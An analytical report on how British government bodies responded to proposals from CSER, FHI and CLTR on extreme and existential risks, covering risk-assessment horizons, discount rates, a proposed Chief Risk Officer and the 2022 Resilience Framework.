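The Cabinet Office's *National Resilience Strategy* (2021) was less encouraging. It divided the worst dangers into groups. Catastrophic risks were very unlikely but would do such widespread harm that they needed their own plans. Its examples included AI, widespread power cuts and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Cabinet Office wanted a more effective system for these risks, with enough oversight to ensure adequate planning. But it thought some "more existential risks", such as a large meteor strike, were so unlikely that planning for them might not be practicable. It suggested that other organisations could watch for changes in the odds, and named FHI and the "Centre for Existential Risk", meaning CSER.

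So the researchers had official recognition, but only for spotting risks. In the document, officials did include AI among the risks that government should plan for. They had also asked respondents how they assessed extreme events when there was little or no data, a question well suited to CSER.

### CSER's reply

Eight CSER researchers submitted their answers, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021), on 27 September, the last day of the consultation. They had some reason to be pleased, because five days earlier Johnson had quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations and the government had published an AI strategy that took the long-term risk from advanced AI seriously. But they rejected the idea that existential risks were too unlikely to plan for.

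The researchers argued that a risk's rarity alone is no reason to do nothing about it. They began with the Cabinet Office's own example, a large asteroid strike. The chance of one in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies both run programmes to defend the planet against it.

They then argued that many of the dangers are not rare over a lifetime. According to one set of models, the chance of nuclear war could be as high as 1.17% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding it for 77 years would be 0.9883 to the power of 77, or about 40%, so a child born today would have a nearly 60% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. But 1.17% is a high-end figure, and a nuclear war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of nuclear war causing one in the next hundred years at one in a thousand.

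Their third example was climate change, which *Future Proof* had left to others. Some research gave a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming by 2100 if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million. Measures against the likely harm from warming would also reduce the chance of that extreme outcome, so the government did not need to wait for proof that the worst case was coming.

The two sides partly misunderstood each other's terms. The Cabinet Office seems to have used "existential" for remote natural events and put AI and biological attacks under "catastrophic". The researchers use "existential" to describe how bad the outcome is, whatever the cause, and consider AI and engineered pandemics the most likely causes. Maas and colleagues noticed the problem and asked the government to add their definitions to its glossary. Severe flooding could count as a catastrophic risk under the government's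 definition.

They also wanted extreme risks in the strategy's opening vision, where every department would see them. They asked what CSER and FHI should report if they were to monitor these risks, and what the government would do if they announced that a risk had suddenly grown. They offered to do much more than monitor, including analysing policy and helping officials plan under uncertainty.

The reply repeated, at least in part, 13 of *Future Proof*'s 19 recommendations, and cited it for most of them. This was hardly independent support, as Belfield and Jess Whittlestone had worked on both. But the reply also added ideas that were not in *Future Proof*. Maas and colleagues argued that injustice can drive global risks and make countries less able to cope with them, and suggested citizens' assemblies to find out which risks the public would accept. They urged caution about giving ministers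 more emergency powers without democratic oversight. At more than thirty pages, the reply is thoughtful but diffuse, and it does not make clear which three or four things CSER wanted most.

### The joint paper of 2022

The Cabinet Office had warned that it would not consider late replies, and it published its response to the consultation on 15 December 2021, according to its consultation web page, *National Resilience Strategy* (2021). The strategy itself had still not appeared when the leaders of the campaign tried once more, with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. Ord signed it for FHI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for CSER and Mercer for CLTR. The paper has no date, but the signatories call the Integrated Review "last year's" and count it as progress in the past twelve months, so they probably wrote it in early 2022. By then it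 had no formal place in the process, so officials were free to ignore it.

It is two pages long, with an annex, and sets out a plan in two steps. The British government would first look much further ahead than two years in its classified risk assessment, adopt the three lines of defence, and strengthen its work on biological and AI risks. It would then encourage other countries to do the same, through annual meetings of national risk officers and light arrangements among members of the United Nations that might one day lead to a treaty.

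The table follows some of the requests from one text to the next. A dash means that the text did not make the request.

| Request | Bostrom, September 2020 | Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Maas and colleagues, September 2021 | Joint paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body for biological security | possibly a new national institute | one body, ideally a new national centre | one body | a new national centre |
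| Metagenomic testing | nationwide within five years | a £3 million prize | – | – |
| Controls on DNA synthesis | a few licensed providers | screening of all orders, by law if necessary | – | – |
| A Chief Risk Officer | – | yes | yes | yes, or a similar post |
| Tracking progress in AI | – | yes | yes, in more detail | yes |
| No AI in nuclear command | – | yes | yes | – |
| Computing for researchers | – | £35 million a year | £35 million a year | – |

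Some of the changes reflect the purpose of each text. A resilience strategy was not the natural place for rules on nuclear command, and the joint paper referred readers to *Future Proof* for the full list of costed recommendations. But the order of priorities had also changed. Bostrom had started with particular dangers and technologies and mentioned a new institution almost as an afterthought. By 2022 institutions came first, and the paper's annex was entirely about them.

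The signatories had good reasons for this. The Lords committee had also called for a Chief Risk Officer in December 2021, and the signatories had heard that officials across Whitehall were already exploring the three lines of defence. A request that officials were half inclined to grant was a better use of two pages than one they had not thought about. But as a result, the campaign's last joint appeal before the government published its strategy in December 2022 left out the most specific measures against engineered pandemics, such as screening DNA orders.

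## Assessing rare and catastrophic risks

The campaigners wanted to fix the National Security Risk Assessment first, because a danger left off the list has no department responsible for it and no plan. Ord and colleagues thought Britain identified risks reasonably well compared with other countries, but that its method tended to miss the ones they studied: rare risks, future risks, and risks whose odds nobody could estimate with confidence.

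Much of the detail came from Hilton and Baylon's *Risk management in the UK* (2020). They interviewed twelve current and former civil servants, including some from the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England. Most of the interviews took place in 2019, according to the APPG for Future Generations, so some officials had doubts about the system before the pandemic. Twelve people is a small sample, though, and the criticisms of pandemic planning had the benefit of hindsight, as Hilton acknowledged.

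### How officials scored a risk

The 2019 assessment listed about 130 risks, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, the public version of its 2021 review, explains how officials compiled it. Departments identified dangers in their own fields that could plausibly happen within two years and do significant harm. For each one, officials estimated the chance of the department's reasonable worst-case scenario happening in the next year and put it in one of five bands. They also scored the harm from 0 to 5 on seven measures, such as human welfare and economic damage, and combined the scores into one. Independent experts challenged the results before the risks went onto the grid.

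The bands at the edge of the grid had no outer limit. In the 2020 public register, the lowest likelihood band covered everything below 1 in 500 a year, and the highest band for deaths covered everything above 1,000. Judged by deaths alone, a 1 in 600 annual chance of losing 1,200 people therefore fell in the same box as a 1 in 600 annual chance of losing 60 million, even though the first averages two deaths a year and the second 100,000.

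In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the Lords committee in February 2021, Hilton argued that this cap played down the worst dangers. If the scale had continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 and the 2008 financial crisis about 7. Each step multiplied the number of deaths by roughly five, so a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would have scored 11.

According to Hilton, the list also left out anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. Hilton said this could miss, for example, a supervolcano that stopped food production worldwide, which might be cheap to prepare for by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that can live on wood and then feed people.

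But the floor does not explain why the campaigners' main worries were missing. Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1 in 950 a year, and his one-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics comes to about 1 in 2,950. Both are far above the floor. The bigger obstacles were that officials had no record from which to estimate such risks and looked only two years ahead.

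### What makes a worst case reasonable

The 2020 register defined the reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, after discounting "highly unlikely variations". Hilton could not tell what this meant in practice, or how officials ensured that different departments' worst cases were comparable. For instance, the financial crisis described in the register seemed to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than the one in other government estimates, which put the chance at 4.5% and the cost at 63% of national income, or about £1.2 trillion.

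Planning for pandemic influenza suggests one reason for the confusion. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a Commons committee that the true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those it infected. Planners had thought this "almost unpreparable for", so they based their plans on the 1918 Spanish flu instead, which the health service could prepare for at a reasonable cost.

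These scenarios are a sensible basis for deciding what a hospital should prepare for, but they are a poor measure of how bad a pandemic could be, and officials were using them for both purposes. A minister looking at the grid could easily have assumed that a risk could get no worse than the scenario the government had planned for. Hilton proposed writing two scenarios for each risk, an approach borrowed from private companies. One would describe the damage if nobody did anything, and could be used to compare risks. The other would describe the damage that remained after all the planned precautions, so ministers could see what they were choosing to accept.

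Hilton also thought officials relied too much on recent events. Officials added volcanic ash to the classified list only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was good evidence of the risk dating back to the 1700s. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about AI or engineered viruses, because even older historical records would not help officials assess those risks.

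### Measuring vulnerability

A grid of likelihood and impact does not show how well the country would cope. Ord and colleagues wanted officials to assess vulnerability as well, by asking how effective the existing precautions and crisis plans were and how well officials had documented them. Hilton thought this would also let officials fix gaps in the country's defences without first agreeing on the odds, because a gap exists whether the danger is two years away or twenty.

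The Lords committee proposed using a second grid, of impact against vulnerability, alongside the existing one. The Royal Academy of Engineering went further, recommending that likelihood should no longer be the main basis for prioritising risks and that the government should test a grid of impact against preparedness on a single risk. Under the old method, officials considered vulnerability when estimating the likelihood of attacks, but they did not score it separately for every risk.

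Covid-19 shows why a vulnerability score might help and how it could go wrong. In 2019 an international index ranked Britain second in the world for health security, and officials were confident in their plans for influenza. They would probably have rated their own preparedness highly. Yet they had run a large pandemic exercise called Cygnus in 2016, and its report concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Another exercise that year, on the coronavirus MERS, had raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. A score based on those exercises would have been much more useful than one based on officials' opinions of their own plans.

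### How far ahead to look

According to Hilton, who cites a briefing by Parliament's science office, officials looked five years ahead until 2019 and did some longer-term thinking as well. They then cut how far they looked ahead to two years and dropped much of the longer-term thinking.

The length of the assessment window can change which of two risks looks greater. For example, one hypothetical risk has a 1% chance of happening each year. Another cannot happen for the first five years, perhaps because the technology does not exist yet, and then has a 2% chance each year.

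| Years ahead | 1% every year | Nothing for five years, then 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0% |
| 15 | 14% | 18% |
| 25 | 22% | 33% |

For the second risk, only the last 20 of the 25 years count. The chance of getting through them without a disaster is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67%, so the chance of disaster is 33%.

The first risk is a weak argument for a long window. Its probability rises from 2% to 22% as the window lengthens, but anyone who knows the annual figure can work that out, and the risk is on the list either way. The second risk is a stronger argument, because it is the larger of the two over 25 years but scores zero in both a two-year and a five-year assessment. No department would own it, and the five safe years, which are the best time to prepare, would pass without a plan. Ord and colleagues see AI and biotechnology as risks of this kind, which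 grow as the tools improve. Hilton's more ordinary example was disinformation, which had been a growing problem for years but appeared in the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone masts.

In practice, officials have to work out figures like the 2% and the five years themselves. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) argued that for malicious risks the uncertainty becomes unacceptable beyond two years. This is a fair point about terrorists and hostile states, whose plans can change quickly. A guess about 2045 could also look as reliable as a flood estimate based on decades of records if both were plotted on the same grid.

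A longer list could also dilute attention. Some of the civil servants Hilton and Baylon interviewed said decision-makers would engage only with concrete, imminent risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering said that a short period leaves too little time to build up defences, while a long one can make it unclear who should act.

These are good reasons not to put every risk on a 25-year grid, but weaker reasons not to look 25 years ahead at all. Leaving out a risk because its odds are uncertain has much the same effect as estimating them at zero, which is also a guess. Officials could look far ahead without precise odds, as Britain's electricity system operator does when it publishes four possible paths for energy supply and demand up to 2050. Planners use these to find investments they are unlikely to regret on any of the paths. A separate long-range assessment of this kind would keep the main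 list short enough for emergency planners to use.

### The reforms of 2022

The Lords committee had some authority on the assessment because the government let its members read the less secret of the two classified versions. The committee found that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks, and was not rigorous enough to justify officials' confidence in it. The Royal Academy of Engineering studied how industries such as nuclear power and chemicals handle danger, and made 13 recommendations. It too wanted several scenarios for each risk, more outside experts, and a separate process for slow-moving problems.

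Officials accepted much of this. In March 2022 they agreed to include several scenarios for a risk when different versions of it would need different responses, and to look up to five years ahead where they could. They finished a new assessment that autumn, and the UK Government confirmed in the Resilience Framework in December that it had used the new method. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which introduces the 2023 public edition, officials now assess non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones over two.

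| Position | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| 2019 assessment | 2 years |
| Lords committee, December 2021 | 5 years, plus a 15-year assessment of chronic, unlikely, unpredictable and very serious risks |
| 2022 assessment | 5 years for non-malicious risks, 2 for malicious ones |
| CLTR, December 2022 | 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks |

Before 2019, officials had assessed risks over roughly five years, so for accidents and natural hazards the change largely reversed a recent cut. The period for malicious risks, which include a deliberately released virus, Ord's main worry about pandemics, stayed at two years. In its reply to the Lords committee, the government quoted the request for a 15-year assessment but did not directly answer it.

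CLTR's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* (Ginns and Dannreuther, 2022) welcomed the longer, five-year period but said it would not capture all the chronic catastrophic and existential risks, which needed 15 to 25 years and perhaps a register of their own. The table of invented risks supports the view that five years is too short. It also suggests that 15 years, which the Lords had already asked for, would have been enough to get such a risk onto the list.

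The requests for a longer horizon and for clearer worst-case scenarios both count as partly adopted. For the second, officials added more scenarios but kept the old definition. The phrase that had puzzled Hilton, about discounting highly unlikely variations, appears word for word in the 2023 register.

Outside scrutiny also improved. Besides commissioning the Academy's review, officials consulted several hundred people, including academics and local emergency planners. Hilton had suggested several ways to involve more academic experts, including copying Switzerland, where the government sends its whole risk assessment to a research institute for a second opinion. British officials instead invited experts into their own process and promised to expand their advisory groups by 2025. Hilton's proposal was also only partly adopted, since experts whom officials choose and consult are less independent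 than an institute that reviews the finished work.

The request on vulnerability saw the least progress and counts as acknowledged. In March 2022 officials said they would consider a more focused approach and would show more clearly how the existing method took vulnerability into account. In the Framework, the UK Government promised to improve how it factored in vulnerabilities but did not explain how, as Ginns and Dannreuther complained. It also planned a new measure of which communities would suffer most in an emergency, which is valuable but does not assess whether the country's precautions would work.

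### Chronic risks, and where AI went

The reform also separated acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are discrete events, such as major fires or terrorist attacks. Chronic risks, such as antimicrobial resistance (germs ceasing to respond to medicines), are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The old assessment had put both on the same grid. This made little sense, because it meant estimating how likely antimicrobial resistance was to occur in the next year when it was already occurring.

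Separating chronic risks from acute ones made the main list more useful to emergency responders. It suited AI less well, because AI progresses gradually, like a chronic risk, but the disaster Ord fears could arrive suddenly, like an acute one. If officials treated AI only as a chronic risk, they might never plan for a sudden disaster, but if they treated it only as an acute risk, they would again have to ask whether the disaster could happen within five years.

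The new process for chronic risks was also slow to appear. By the end of 2022 officials had agreed to assess these risks differently but had published no such assessment, so the request for a long-range assessment counts as acknowledged. The 2023 register left chronic risks out of its main list and said the government was still setting up a process for them. It briefly mentioned AI as an example, with disinformation and lost economic competitiveness among the possible harms. A UK Government progress report a year after the Framework said officials had been working on how to define chronic risks. By then, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was asking officials to score the risks, register them over a longer period and look for gaps in the precautions.

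In July 2025, four years after *Future Proof*, the Cabinet Office published its first Chronic Risks Analysis, which covered 26 risks, including AI. It was close to the separate list the campaigners had suggested. Such a list suits AI better than a risk matrix that looks two years ahead, provided that somebody also plans for AI risks that emerge suddenly.

### Research on long-term forecasting

Planning further ahead is only useful if people can make sensible predictions about the distant future, so Ord and colleagues asked the government to fund extensive research on forecasting. They thought Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's existing internal forecasting platform, could lead this research. They were impressed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who runs tournaments in which people put numbers on their predictions and researchers later check who was right. They also admired the Office for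 Budget Responsibility for publicly checking its old economic forecasts every year.

Forecasters get better by finding out when they were wrong, which is hard to arrange for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 2%. The first forecast implies a 78% chance of no catastrophe in 25 years, and the second implies 60%. If 25 years passed without one, the government would have only slightly more reason to believe the first forecaster. Ord and colleagues accepted that forecasting had so far dealt mainly with the near future. Forecasting tournaments could still help with the steps on the way to a disaster, such as when a laboratory will first manage some dangerous technique, because those predictions can be checked sooner.

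The other half of their request was for more civil servants to learn adaptive planning, which means choosing a plan that can change as events unfold, so that it doesn't depend on a forecast. For example, the planners behind Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from flooding, did not have to know how fast the sea would rise because they designed the plan to adjust to different rates.

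Officials did more on this second half. By March 2022 the Government Office for Science was offering civil servants free quarterly training in thinking about the future and had added the subject to the professional standards for policy staff. It also planned to study how long-term trends, such as an ageing population and climate change, might affect the risks on the national list. These efforts explore possible futures more than they test predictions. Officials announced no research programme on long-range forecasting, so the recommendation counts as partly adopted.

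### The Treasury's discount rate

Even when officials have assessed a risk well, measures to address it have to compete for funding. The Treasury's Green Book is the guide departments use to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. It discounts future costs and benefits, at a standard rate of 3.5% a year, so they count for less the further off they are. Ord and colleagues wanted a lower rate, so that policies would not leave future generations disproportionately worse off.

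The Treasury builds its rate from a formula:

r = δ + L + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the preference for having something sooner simply because it is sooner, and the Treasury sets it at 0.5%. L, set at 1%, allows for the chance that some upheaval will wipe out or transform a project's benefits. μg reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The Treasury assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2% a year (g). It sets μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, at 1, so μg is 2%. The total is 0.5 + 1 + 2, or 3.5%.

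Ord and colleagues asked for the first part to be zero. The moral case for this is fairly strong. A person may reasonably prefer a treat today to the same treat next year, but it is harder to see why a death should matter less because the victim was born later. The usual reply is that most citizens are impatient, and a government should reflect their actual preferences.

The change would make a modest difference. At a constant 3.5%, a loss of £1 billion in 50 years counts as £179 million today, and at 3% it counts as £228 million. The Treasury's discount rates fall over time, however. Its standard rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% from year 31 to year 75, and it keeps falling to 1% after 300 years. Its existing alternative schedule, which excludes pure time preference, starts at 3% and falls to 2.57% after year 30.

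| £1 billion lost in 50 years | Constant rate | Official declining schedule |
|---|---|---|
| With pure time preference | £179 million | £197 million |
| Without it | £228 million | £248 million |

Removing pure time preference increases the weight given to the loss by about a quarter. Ord and colleagues also wanted the discount rate to fall faster in the long run, but did not propose a new schedule.

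The researchers wanted the Green Book to state that its discounting formula does not work for major disasters, because these could shrink the economy. This was their least prominent request on discounting, but it may have been the most important. The formula assumes that the victims of a future catastrophe will be much richer than people today. If they were no richer, the growth part of the discount rate would disappear, leaving a rate of 1.5%, and a £1 billion loss 50 years from now would count as £475 million. If consumption shrank by 1% a year over those 50 years, the loss would count as £779 million. The growth assumption affects the result far more than the half a percentage point for impatience.

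The Treasury's allowance for upheaval covers much more than existential catastrophe. It includes wars, natural disasters and even new technology that makes a project obsolete. This is why it can be so much higher than Ord's estimates. A 1% chance every year adds up to 63% over a century, nearly four times the one in six in *The Precipice*. Ord and colleagues did not ask the Treasury to change the allowance.

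Discounting was probably not the main reason Britain spent so little on extreme risks. Another pandemic as costly as Covid-19 could arrive as soon as next year, and discounting hardly reduces a loss that soon. A lower discount rate would help more with dangers that are decades away or whose effects last for generations. It would also favour every other project with distant benefits, including railways and reservoirs, so much of any extra spending might go to those.

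At the end of 2022, the Treasury's standard discount rate was still 3.5% and included pure time preference. Treasury guidance older than *Future Proof* already let analysts test the effect of excluding pure time preference for projects with very long-term consequences for later generations, but only as a supplement to the main calculation. This report counts the recommendation as one on which the government took no public action. The Treasury had separately decided in 2021 against a lower rate for environmental effects. In June 2025, after another review of the Green Book, it announced an independent review of the discount rate.

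## Assigning responsibility for extreme risks and checking the plans

In 2021 each risk on the national list had a lead department. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat encouraged departments to plan properly but could not make them. Roger Hargreaves, then its director, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the secretariat's approach was "one of support rather than audit". The committee found that nobody formally audited departments' preparations.

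Charlotte Pickles told the committee that the education department had no pandemic policy of its own, although pandemic influenza had topped the official list of risks for years. The health department led on pandemics, and apparently nobody had the job of checking whether schools were ready. When the Ministry of Defence ran an exercise on Covid-19 and Brexit, it found that departments might be planning in isolation, without understanding how much they would need one another's help.

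The researchers wanted to make specific people responsible for each extreme risk, and to have other people check their work.

### The three lines of defence

Ord (2021) set out the plan in the most detail in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, and *Future Proof* adopted it with a few changes. The first line of defence consists of the people who manage a risk day to day. Ord proposed eight new units for this, each with two to six civil servants, inside existing departments and public bodies.

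| Unit | Where it would sit | Officials | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | business department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | health department | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electricity grid | business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 |
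| Research on extreme risks | UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International work | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

The second line would be an Office of Risk Management with a staff of 11 under a Chief Risk Officer, who would be paid £120,000 a year. This official would assign risks to ministers, hold ministers to account for their plans, and help departments improve those plans. Large companies often have a chief risk officer, who typically reports to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee. Ord wanted the same arrangement in government, with the Chief Risk Officer reporting to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and the chair of a new oversight committee. The Chief Risk Officer could then raise a problem with the chair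 even if the Cabinet Secretary wanted to hide it.

A National Extreme Risks Institute, with a staff of 13, would form the third line. It would be legally independent of government, and its experts would have security clearance to read confidential plans. It would make its own assessments of extreme risks, audit departments, and look for dangers that no minister was clearly responsible for. The oversight committee would bring all three lines together.

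Two details of the design are awkward. Ord wanted the Chief Risk Officer's team to be a public body outside any department, but also thought it should ideally grow out of the Secretariat, which was part of the Cabinet Office. Ord also suggested that the institute's head chair the oversight committee, who would then have supervised the official the institute was supposed to audit. Ord and colleagues suggested a member of Parliament as an alternative chair, which would have avoided this conflict.

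The three lines would have employed 48 people and cost £4.12 million a year. Ord added £4.14 million a year for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on a first round of projects, bringing the total to the £8.3 million in *Future Proof*. These projects included a red team, new AI experts in government and a safety body for military software, all of which *Future Proof* also priced as separate recommendations. It therefore seems to have counted about £4 million twice, so the whole plan would probably have cost a little less than the £53.4 million a year its prices add up to.

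An earlier version of the proposal, which Ord sent to the Lords committee, gave the Chief Risk Officer's job to a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks. The appointee would have needed to be senior and, in Ord's view, motivated more by extreme risks than by short-term emergencies or their own career. A post inside the national security staff would have been easier to create, but its holder would have found it harder to claim independence.

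### How a plan for a long blackout would pass through them

The electricity grid is a good test of this system because so much else depends on it. A severe solar storm could damage the network and cut off power to much of the country for weeks. Ord and colleagues warned that in a long power cut, food and medicine would spoil, communications would collapse, and fuel and water would stop flowing. In the worst case, nuclear reactors would melt down.

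The two officials in the grid unit would be responsible for this risk. They would find out how long the network would take to restart, work out a plan with the electricity industry and put it to the business secretary. The minister would decide what to do and would answer to Parliament if the plan failed, as under the existing system.

The plan would then go to the Office of Risk Management, where a single official would cover both the grid and international work. The office would judge whether the plan was good enough and rate how vulnerable the country still was, taking into account how fast the storm would arrive. It might find that the plan relied on hospitals' backup generators but that nobody had worked out how to deliver fuel to them once the depot pumps lost power. The Chief Risk Officer could object to the plan and give the missing part to a named minister, perhaps in another department.

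The institute's grid expert would check the work of both. If the Chief Risk Officer had let a weak plan through to avoid a row with the business department, the institute could object as well. It would submit recommendations to the Office of Risk Management, and issue a major report alongside each national risk assessment and each Spending Review. It would be accountable to Parliament, so MPs could take up its findings with the minister. (Some of them would have to stay secret, since a list of the grid's weak points would be useful to an attacker.)

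Nobody in this chain could force the business secretary to spend money. Ord and colleagues said that the Chief Risk Officer would hold ministers to account, but not what would happen if a minister heard the objection and did nothing. Under their system, the minister would at least have to ignore two separate warnings, whereas the existing system might not have produced any.

### Who should do the auditing

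Ord and colleagues acknowledged that, instead of creating a new institute, the government could give the third line to the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending on Parliament's behalf. They called this a "lighter-touch option" but objected that the NAO would lack expertise in extreme risks. That seems fixable, because the NAO could have hired the six subject experts planned for the 13-person institute, who would have cost about £474,000 a year in total. A bigger difficulty is that the law does not let the NAO question the merits of the government's policy objectives. It could report that a department had spent its pandemic budget badly, but it would have a weaker legal basis for arguing that ministers had chosen to prepare for the wrong kind of pandemic.

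The Climate Change Committee offered another model. Parliament set it up in 2008 to advise on emissions targets and report on progress every year, and the government is legally required to reply. *Future Proof* included no such duty to reply to the institute. Some of the Lords committee's witnesses wanted a body with legal powers, including Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister who had also endorsed *Future Proof*. Letwin thought a minister for resilience would be starved of funds and powerless, because such a minister would never have the rank to tell the Chancellor to spend more on something that was not happening. The same objection could apply to an official paid £120,000 a year.

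The Climate Change Committee can compare emissions with a target set in law, so anyone can see whether the government has missed it. No comparable number exists for readiness against an engineered virus or unsafe AI, so an auditor would have to rely on judgement, which ministers can more easily dispute.

Ord and colleagues preferred to fund the institute through an endowment, but they did not say how large it should be. The institute's running costs were £1.02 million a year, so if it could safely spend 3% to 4% of its endowment annually, it would have needed about £26 million to £34 million. That is a lot to commit to an untested body of 13 people, and ministers would have found it hard to close if its work was poor. Annual funding avoids those problems but lets the government cut the institute's budget in retaliation for critical audits.

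Ord also wanted the institute to be able to raise its own money, and his plan included a head of fundraising. In the evidence to the Lords, he mentioned philanthropists who might contribute about £5 million to the scheme and about 20 experts interested in leading or working in the new bodies. Private money would have made the institute less dependent on ministers but more dependent on donors, who have their own priorities. A legal duty on the government to respond to the auditor would probably have been more useful than an endowment. It would have cost almost nothing and worked equally well for a new institute or an expanded NAO.

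### The objection about silos

Ord and colleagues themselves raised the objection that their structure might create a silo that the rest of government could ignore. A department might leave extreme risks to its small specialist unit, and the units might talk mainly to the Chief Risk Officer. They replied that the main problem was "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". Without a single person responsible, extreme risks would keep losing out to more urgent matters. The oversight committee would handle coordination.

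This reply is only partly convincing, because the Lords committee's evidence showed that coordination was a serious problem too. A school closure plan was missing partly because pandemics belonged to another department. But the power to give part of a risk to a second minister, as in the hospital fuel example, would have helped with both problems. Ord's staffing plan also did more to address silos than the short reply suggests. By their job descriptions, 12 of the 24 officials in the eight units were coordinators of some kind. In the grid unit, only the head was left to work on the grid full time.

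The Cabinet Office said in March 2022 that any change should avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". If one official were in charge of risk for the whole government, a minister might decide that preparing for a blackout was that official's job rather than their own.

The best answer to this objection is in the joint paper that FHI, CSER and CLTR had published the month before. CSER compared the Chief Risk Officer to a conductor, who does not also play the solos. Departments would still own their risks and need their own experts. *Future Proof* had blurred this distinction by giving the Chief Risk Officer "overall responsibility for risk management across Government" while also saying that ministers would remain accountable. Still, the danger ministers described depends on how the government words the job description, and it seems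 a weak reason not to create the job.

### What the Lords committee wanted

In December 2021, six months after *Future Proof*, the Lords committee also called for a Chief Risk Officer. Two of its 12 members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had ties to CSER and had endorsed *Future Proof*, so the committee's support was not entirely independent. But it had also heard from 85 witnesses, many of whom had no connection with the researchers and wanted someone from outside to challenge the departments.

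In the Lords version, the Chief Risk Officer would run an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside any department. The office would set standards, audit departments against them and publish its own analysis of how prepared Britain was. A standing council of experts would advise it. The office would also keep a digital library of the lessons from every major exercise and emergency. This was a sensible response to the government's habit of failing to act on what it learned in exercises.

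The committee admitted that Parliament had been too passive. Pickles had pointed out that Parliament's last report on the risk of a pandemic was more than a decade old. The committee wanted both Houses to debate the national risk assessment every year, and it wanted a new joint committee of MPs and peers to scrutinise the plans.

The biggest difference from *Future Proof* is that one body would do the work of both the second and third lines, setting the standards and judging whether departments had met them. This is simpler and probably cheaper, but only the advisory council and Parliament would check the Chief Risk Officer's own work. In their joint paper, the researchers welcomed the Lords report but called a clear distinction between the second and third lines "fundamental".

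### Accepted in principle

The government replied in March 2022 that it agreed with the committee's findings in spirit. Of the 30 recommendations, it accepted nine outright, agreed with the principle of 18, refused two and left one, on renaming the Secretariat, to a separate review. It refused to pay volunteers for workdays they missed while helping in an emergency, or to place a new legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish their plans for keeping services running.

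The Office for Preparedness and Resilience and the Chief Risk Officer were among the 18. The Cabinet Office promised to consider both further after two other inquiries had finished. One was a review of the government's ability to handle crises, led by the Home Office's top official. The other was the Covid-19 inquiry, which did not publish its first report until July 2024. In the meantime, officials would test a new way of checking preparations against common standards, and a Treasury team would work on making risk management more professional.

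Ministers had already set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council to oversee resilience, replacing the one the government had dropped in 2019. The Lords had asked for this, and it was an improvement. But its members were ministers, who would be supervising plans that they and their colleagues had approved.

### The Resilience Framework

The Resilience Framework, which the government published in December 2022, included neither of the new institutions. The table compares its main features with what the researchers and the Lords had proposed.

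| | Researchers, June 2021 | Lords committee, December 2021 | Framework, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Chief Risk Officer | Chief Risk Officer | Head of Resilience |
| Supporting body | Office of Risk Management | Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office |
| Auditor of departments | independent institute | the same office | no independent auditor |
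| Oversight | committee with an independent chair | expert council, and a joint committee of MPs and peers | sub-committee of ministers |
| Regular report | by the institute | annual audits and a yearly debate in Parliament | annual statement by a minister |

The Resilience Directorate was to concentrate on preventing acute and chronic risks, whereas the old system had, by the UK Government's own account, dealt more with the consequences of crises. Officials had separated the directorate from the unit that responds to emergencies. This separation was useful because people handling a flood have little time to think about a solar storm. It addressed the problem of urgency that Ord and colleagues had described, but did not change who was accountable to whom.

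The Head of Resilience was the nearest thing to a Chief Risk Officer. According to the UK Government's announcement, this official would "guide best practice, encourage adherence to standards, and set guidance". This wording is much weaker than that of *Future Proof*, whose Chief Risk Officer could have assigned a risk to a minister, then demanded a proper plan for it, and gone to an independent committee if senior colleagues wanted to drop the matter. The Head of Resilience was to encourage departments, much as the Secretariat had done.

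If the grid plan left out fuel for hospitals, a Head of Resilience could advise the business department to fix the plan. If the department refused, the Head of Resilience could try to interest the ministers on the sub-committee. This might achieve a lot if the official was determined and had the Prime Minister's support, but the researchers wanted a system that would still work when ministers had lost interest.

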